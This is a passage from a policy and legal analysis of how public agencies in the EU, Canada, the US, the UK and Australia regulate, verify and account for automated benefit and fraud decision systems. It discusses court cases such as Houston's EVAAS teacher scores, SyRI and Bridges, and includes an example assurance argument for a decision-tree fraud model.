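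A conformity assessment then establishes whether the system meets the requirements. For benefit systems, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The Commission can require outside assessment later. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, except when the system continues to learn and the provider described the changes in advance. An agency could therefore retrain such a model every month without a new assessment, even though any proof about the previous version would no longer apply.

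These duties were to begin in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those that assess benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. Systems introduced before these dates are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that introduces a fraud model in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before meeting the requirements. This may discourage agencies from fixing unfair models, because a significant redesign would bring the deadline forward.

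The same regulation lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias if no other data would do. But they may not give other parties access to the data, and they must delete it when they have corrected the bias or when its retention period ends, whichever comes first. An outside auditor who arrives a year later may therefore be unable to repeat the test, so the agency should at least keep the test code and the signed totals.

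Most breaches of the EU AI Act can lead to a fine of up to 15 million euros or, for companies, 3 percent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. But under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be fined, and how much. A supplier could therefore face a large fine for a model while the agency that used it pays nothing.

### Standards that mention proof

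At least one international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), deals directly with formal verification. It explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. It does not cover tree ensembles, and robustness matters less to a benefit claimant than equal treatment or correct eligibility.

European standards carry more legal weight because authorities presume that a provider who follows a harmonised standard meets the matching requirement of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption begins only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. A list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité shows the standards for risk management, logging, transparency and human oversight still in development. The standard for quality management, EN 18286, is further along, and Digital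 Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it came into force. Quality management concerns how an organisation runs its work, so an agency could follow every procedure and still deploy a model that treats two identical applicants differently.

### Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019, covers hand-written rules as well as learned models. A federal department first completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four impact levels. The department publishes the result, tests the data for unintended bias, tells people that a system is involved and explains its decisions. Systems at level II and above need peer review, and at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision.

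The department answers the questions itself, and its answers about safeguards can lower the system's impact level. A system with 55 percent of the maximum impact score belongs on level III. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the points for safeguards, the tool deducts 15 percent from the impact score, and the system drops to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Peer reviewers should therefore check whether the claimed safeguards exist.

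In the United States, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An agency must test such a system before use and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. If the supplier keeps the code secret, the agency may test the system by submitting queries. The agency must also monitor the system, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal where appropriate.

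Agencies had a year to meet these requirements or stop using the system, which is a more direct sanction than any in the other four sets of rules. However, an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement by giving written reasons. The memorandum also binds only federal agencies, while state governments make many of the country's welfare decisions.

The United Kingdom relies on disclosure. Central government departments must publish a record of each relevant tool that describes its purpose, data, risks and place in the decision. They had published only 33 records by January 2025, according to parliament's Public Accounts Committee. A published record can also be wrong, as Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check was.

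The British government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) lists formal verification as a technique, alongside bias audits, impact assessments and conformity assessments. The document is guidance, so departments do not have to follow it.

### Australia's new disclosure duty

Australia's Privacy Act will require disclosure from 10 December 2026. Under the duty described in OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), a paper from the national privacy regulator, an agency's privacy policy must state:

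- what kinds of personal information its decision-making programs use
- what kinds of decisions the programs make alone
- what kinds of decisions they contribute to substantially and directly

The duty applies to decisions that could significantly affect a person's rights or interests, and it covers hand-written rules as well as AI. But it gives people no right to contest a decision or request more information, and the agency does not have to tell them that a program was used in their own case. Western Australia went further in July 2026, requiring public bodies to notify people, explain the automation on request and let them ask for human intervention.

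Even basic disclosure would be an improvement. In October 2025, the OAIC reviewed the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Four disclosed that they did so, and outside sources suggested that two more probably automated decisions too. The reviewers could not tell whether the other 17 did. Yet a privacy policy would not have exposed the missing discretion in the jobseeker payment system. Readers would have learned only that a computer helped to cancel payments, which was already public.

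In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for automated decisions. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* connects this with a dispute over a tool that classifies older people's needs for aged care. The tool became mandatory in November 2025, and the human assessors who collected the data could not override its result. Some people asked for a new assessment because their health had deteriorated and then received a lower level of support. The health department had 834 requests for internal review. Human involvement in a decision can mean little, since the assessors were present in every case but could not correct an obvious mistake.

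Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, a private member's bill introduced on 7 September 2026, would set one standard for the whole government. It would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, let people override high-risk decisions and give those affected a fast right to review. The web page summarising the bill does not mention proof or independent tests. Human review helps people who know that something is wrong and complain, but it is a poor way to find a fault that affects thousands of people without their knowledge.

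Another 2026 bill, on disability support, would move in the opposite direction by letting computers make "evaluative determinations", including those that involve exercising a discretion, according to iTnews. Such a law could give an agency the authority to automate a judgement, but it would not make the judgement easier to specify or check.

### How courts treat a score nobody can check

The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS. The model predicted pupils' test results, and the difference between the predicted and actual results was credited to their teachers. The district wanted to remove most of the teachers rated ineffective. SAS withheld its source code and formulas from both the teachers and the district as trade secrets, and the district did not check the scores itself.

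The teachers' union and several teachers sued the district, which asked a federal court to dismiss their claims. In May 2017, the court rejected most of the claims in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*. The teachers argued, for instance, that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for decisions about their jobs, but the constitution requires very little rationality of a public employer. The court let the teachers go to trial on one claim, that the district had denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something that belongs to them. For teachers with a contract, that included their jobs.

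The court reasoned that fair procedure must give a teacher a chance to show that her score is wrong. Data entry and computer code can both contain mistakes, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores with the limited access he received. The scores also depended on one another, so an error in one teacher's data could change other teachers' scores, and a teacher would have needed everybody's data to check her own. The district would not correct a published score because it would then have had to recalculate the rest.

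The court did not require SAS to reveal its trade secrets. It said that when a policy based on secret algorithms is incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The district settled in October 2017, before trial. It agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of these scores as long as the scores remained unverifiable, and paid $237,000 in legal fees.

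A zero-knowledge proof might have resolved part of this dispute. SAS could have shown that a sealed formula, applied to sealed data, produced each score, without disclosing either. That would have ruled out calculation errors, but even with a valid proof, an error in one teacher's class list would still have affected other teachers' scores, so someone independent would have had to check the data for the whole district. The proof also would not have shown that the formula measured good teaching.

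In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag people to investigate for possible benefit or tax fraud. The state kept the risk model secret, partly so that people could not adapt their behaviour to it. The court found that the legislation was not transparent and verifiable enough to justify the intrusion into private life, and set it aside. Because the model was secret, the court could not establish whether the system discriminated.

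In August, the English Court of Appeal decided *Bridges*, a challenge to the use of facial recognition by South Wales Police. British public bodies must consider how their policies affect equality. The police had never tried to satisfy themselves, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software had no unacceptable racial or sex bias. The supplier had withheld details of its training data as a trade secret. The court found the supplier's secrecy understandable, but held that it did not release the police from their own duty.

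The public bodies in these three cases got into difficulty because nobody could check whether a particular score was wrong or the software was biased. No court had to find that either was true. *Bridges* comes closest to imposing a legal duty to verify, but it leaves the method open, and a well-designed statistical test might be enough.

### An assurance argument for a benefit model

To meet such demands, an agency needs to connect each legal requirement to evidence. Engineers call this an assurance argument. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support, and records what remains uncertain.

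Suppose a European city wants to use a model of 50 small decision trees to select benefit claims for investigation. The city's main assertion is that it can lawfully use this version of the model for this purpose. National law forbids decisions based on nationality, and the city has set its own limits on wrongful flags, meaning flags on correct claims.

| Legal requirement | Property | Method | Remaining doubt | Person responsible | Recheck when |
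|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decisions based on nationality | Changing nationality alone never changes whether a claim gets a flag | Solver proof over every permitted record | Other inputs may act as proxies | Head of modelling | The model, pass mark or permitted range changes |
| Tests against thresholds set in advance | At most 10 percent of correct claims get a flag | Random sample of claims that officials check | Officials may misjudge some claims | Head of statistics | Six months pass, or the mix of claimants changes |
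| No unjustified disadvantage for women or men | Their wrongful-flag rates differ by at most 2 percentage points | The same sample, divided by sex | A court may not accept a gap of 2 points | Equality officer | The sample or the model changes |
| An official decides | No payment stops before an official has recorded reasons | Proof about the case-handling program, and a review of files | Officials may simply follow the flag | Head of casework | The program or the form changes |
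| The approved model is in use | Every flag comes from the approved file | Attestation, with the file's hash in each case record | The claimant's data may be wrong | Head of IT operations | Anyone updates the software or hardware |
| The specification matches the law | Every rule has a link to a provision in force | Signed review by a lawyer | A court may read the provision differently | Chief lawyer | Parliament amends the law or a court interprets it |

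The second and third rows require a large sample. Suppose officials check random claims until they have 5,000 correct ones from women and 5,000 from men. The model flags 425 of the women's claims (8.5 percent) and 400 of the men's (8 percent). The city can be 95 percent confident that the overall rate of wrongful flags is below 9 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.6 to 1.6 percentage points, so the model meets both limits. At 20 minutes per claim, the checks take more than 3,300 hours, or about a year's work for two officials.

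The last column is useful when something changes. In March the investigators have spare time, so a manager proposes a lower pass mark that would flag more claims. The proof about nationality no longer applies, because nationality might now decide cases near the new mark. The head of modelling reruns the solver, which should take only minutes for such a small model. The head of statistics can apply the new mark to the 10,000 claims officials have already checked. If it flags 1,050 (10.5 percent), the proposal fails. Without the table, the manager might have treated the pass mark as a simple setting and changed it without telling anyone.

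Each responsible person should have the power to stop the system. Otherwise, the column only records whom to blame afterwards. The agency also needs an outsider to review the whole argument, because the people who wrote it will tend to overlook the same things. For example, the table has no row on whether the data are accurate, and doubt about their accuracy appears only beside the evidence about the model file. A reviewer could ask the city to show every claimant the recorded data and correct errors before an investigation starts.

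### Accountability for the whole process

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) raise a more basic objection to relying on arguments about a model. They argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that accountability concerns the entire process of making a decision, most of which takes place outside the model. Problems often originate in a system's purpose, in assumptions made during its design or in how staff use it. An explanation of the model, or a proof about it, would not reveal these problems.

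Under English administrative law, a court that reviews an official's decision generally asks whether the official had the power to decide, considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and acted without bias, not whether the decision was right. A judge can investigate much of this without understanding how an AI model works, for instance by looking at which inputs the designers chose and what information reached the official.

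Cobbe and colleagues therefore propose "reviewability", which means keeping the records that someone would need to review the process. They divide it into four stages:

| Stage | Steps that need records |
|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing the impact, procurement |
| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences |
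| Investigation | Audit, disclosure |

An agency's records must show what actually happened, because staff often depart from official procedures. For each step, the agency should work out who may later demand an account and what that person will need. A regulator might want the results of bias tests, while a claimant's lawyer might want the data and reasons in one case. The agency should not keep everything, because too many files can make the important ones hard to find and endanger claimants' privacy.

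Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that when an official makes a decision with a model's help, an examiner has to look at both how the model reached its result and how much the result influenced the official. A proof covers only the first of these.

The objection is largely right, and the Australian jobseeker case supports it. Investigators learned from correspondence between two agencies how both had misunderstood the change from "must" to "may", which a proof about the software would not have revealed. Verification also does little to settle questions about procurement, or about whether a city should score its poorest residents at all.

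But good records cannot replace evidence about the model. The earlier benefit model, for example, refused people with a second nationality if their income was above 900 euros. The agency might have complete minutes, an impact assessment and a signed file for every decision. A solver would have found the rule, but none of these documents would show it if nobody had compared applicants who differed only in nationality.

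Verification can also cover parts of the process, such as the city's rule that an official must record reasons before any payment stops. Reviewability and verification therefore work best together, with the proof included in the records from the testing step. Cobbe and colleagues concede that transparency achieves little unless someone has the power to intervene.

### When a certificate becomes a shield

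Evidence required to hold an agency to account can also make its decisions harder to challenge. Suppose a claimant says that a model treated her unfairly, and the agency replies that the model passed its conformity assessment. A judge without technical training may be reluctant to question an official certificate, and the claimant may not be able to afford an expert. In the EU, the agency may have issued the certificate itself. If it followed a harmonised standard, the model would also be presumed to meet the AI Act's requirements, although that presumption does not establish that the decision about her was lawful.

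A mathematical proof could make this worse because it sounds final. An agency might announce that its model is "proven fair" when it has shown only that changing a person's nationality, and nothing else, never changes whether the model flags them. A woman flagged because of an input that acts as a proxy for sex could have a good case that the proof does not address.

A precise claim is easier to challenge than a vague one. A claimant can hardly disprove an agency's statement that its system is "fair and robust", but could refute a statement that nationality never changes a flag by finding two records that differ only in nationality and are flagged differently. The claimant's side can check such a statement, and any certificate that supports it, only if it can test the model, so a court should be ready to give an independent expert access, under a duty of confidentiality if necessary.

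Courts can also limit what a certificate can be used to prove. Before relying on one, a judge could ask which property it covers, for which inputs and which model file, and what has changed since it was issued. If the claimant's complaint falls outside those limits, the certificate is irrelevant to it. Agencies could print these limits on the certificate in words a claimant can understand.

Agencies may avoid producing evidence if it only gives their opponents something to attack. A department that never tests for bias, for example, has no embarrassing results to disclose. The court in *Bridges* addressed this by holding the absence of evidence against the public body.
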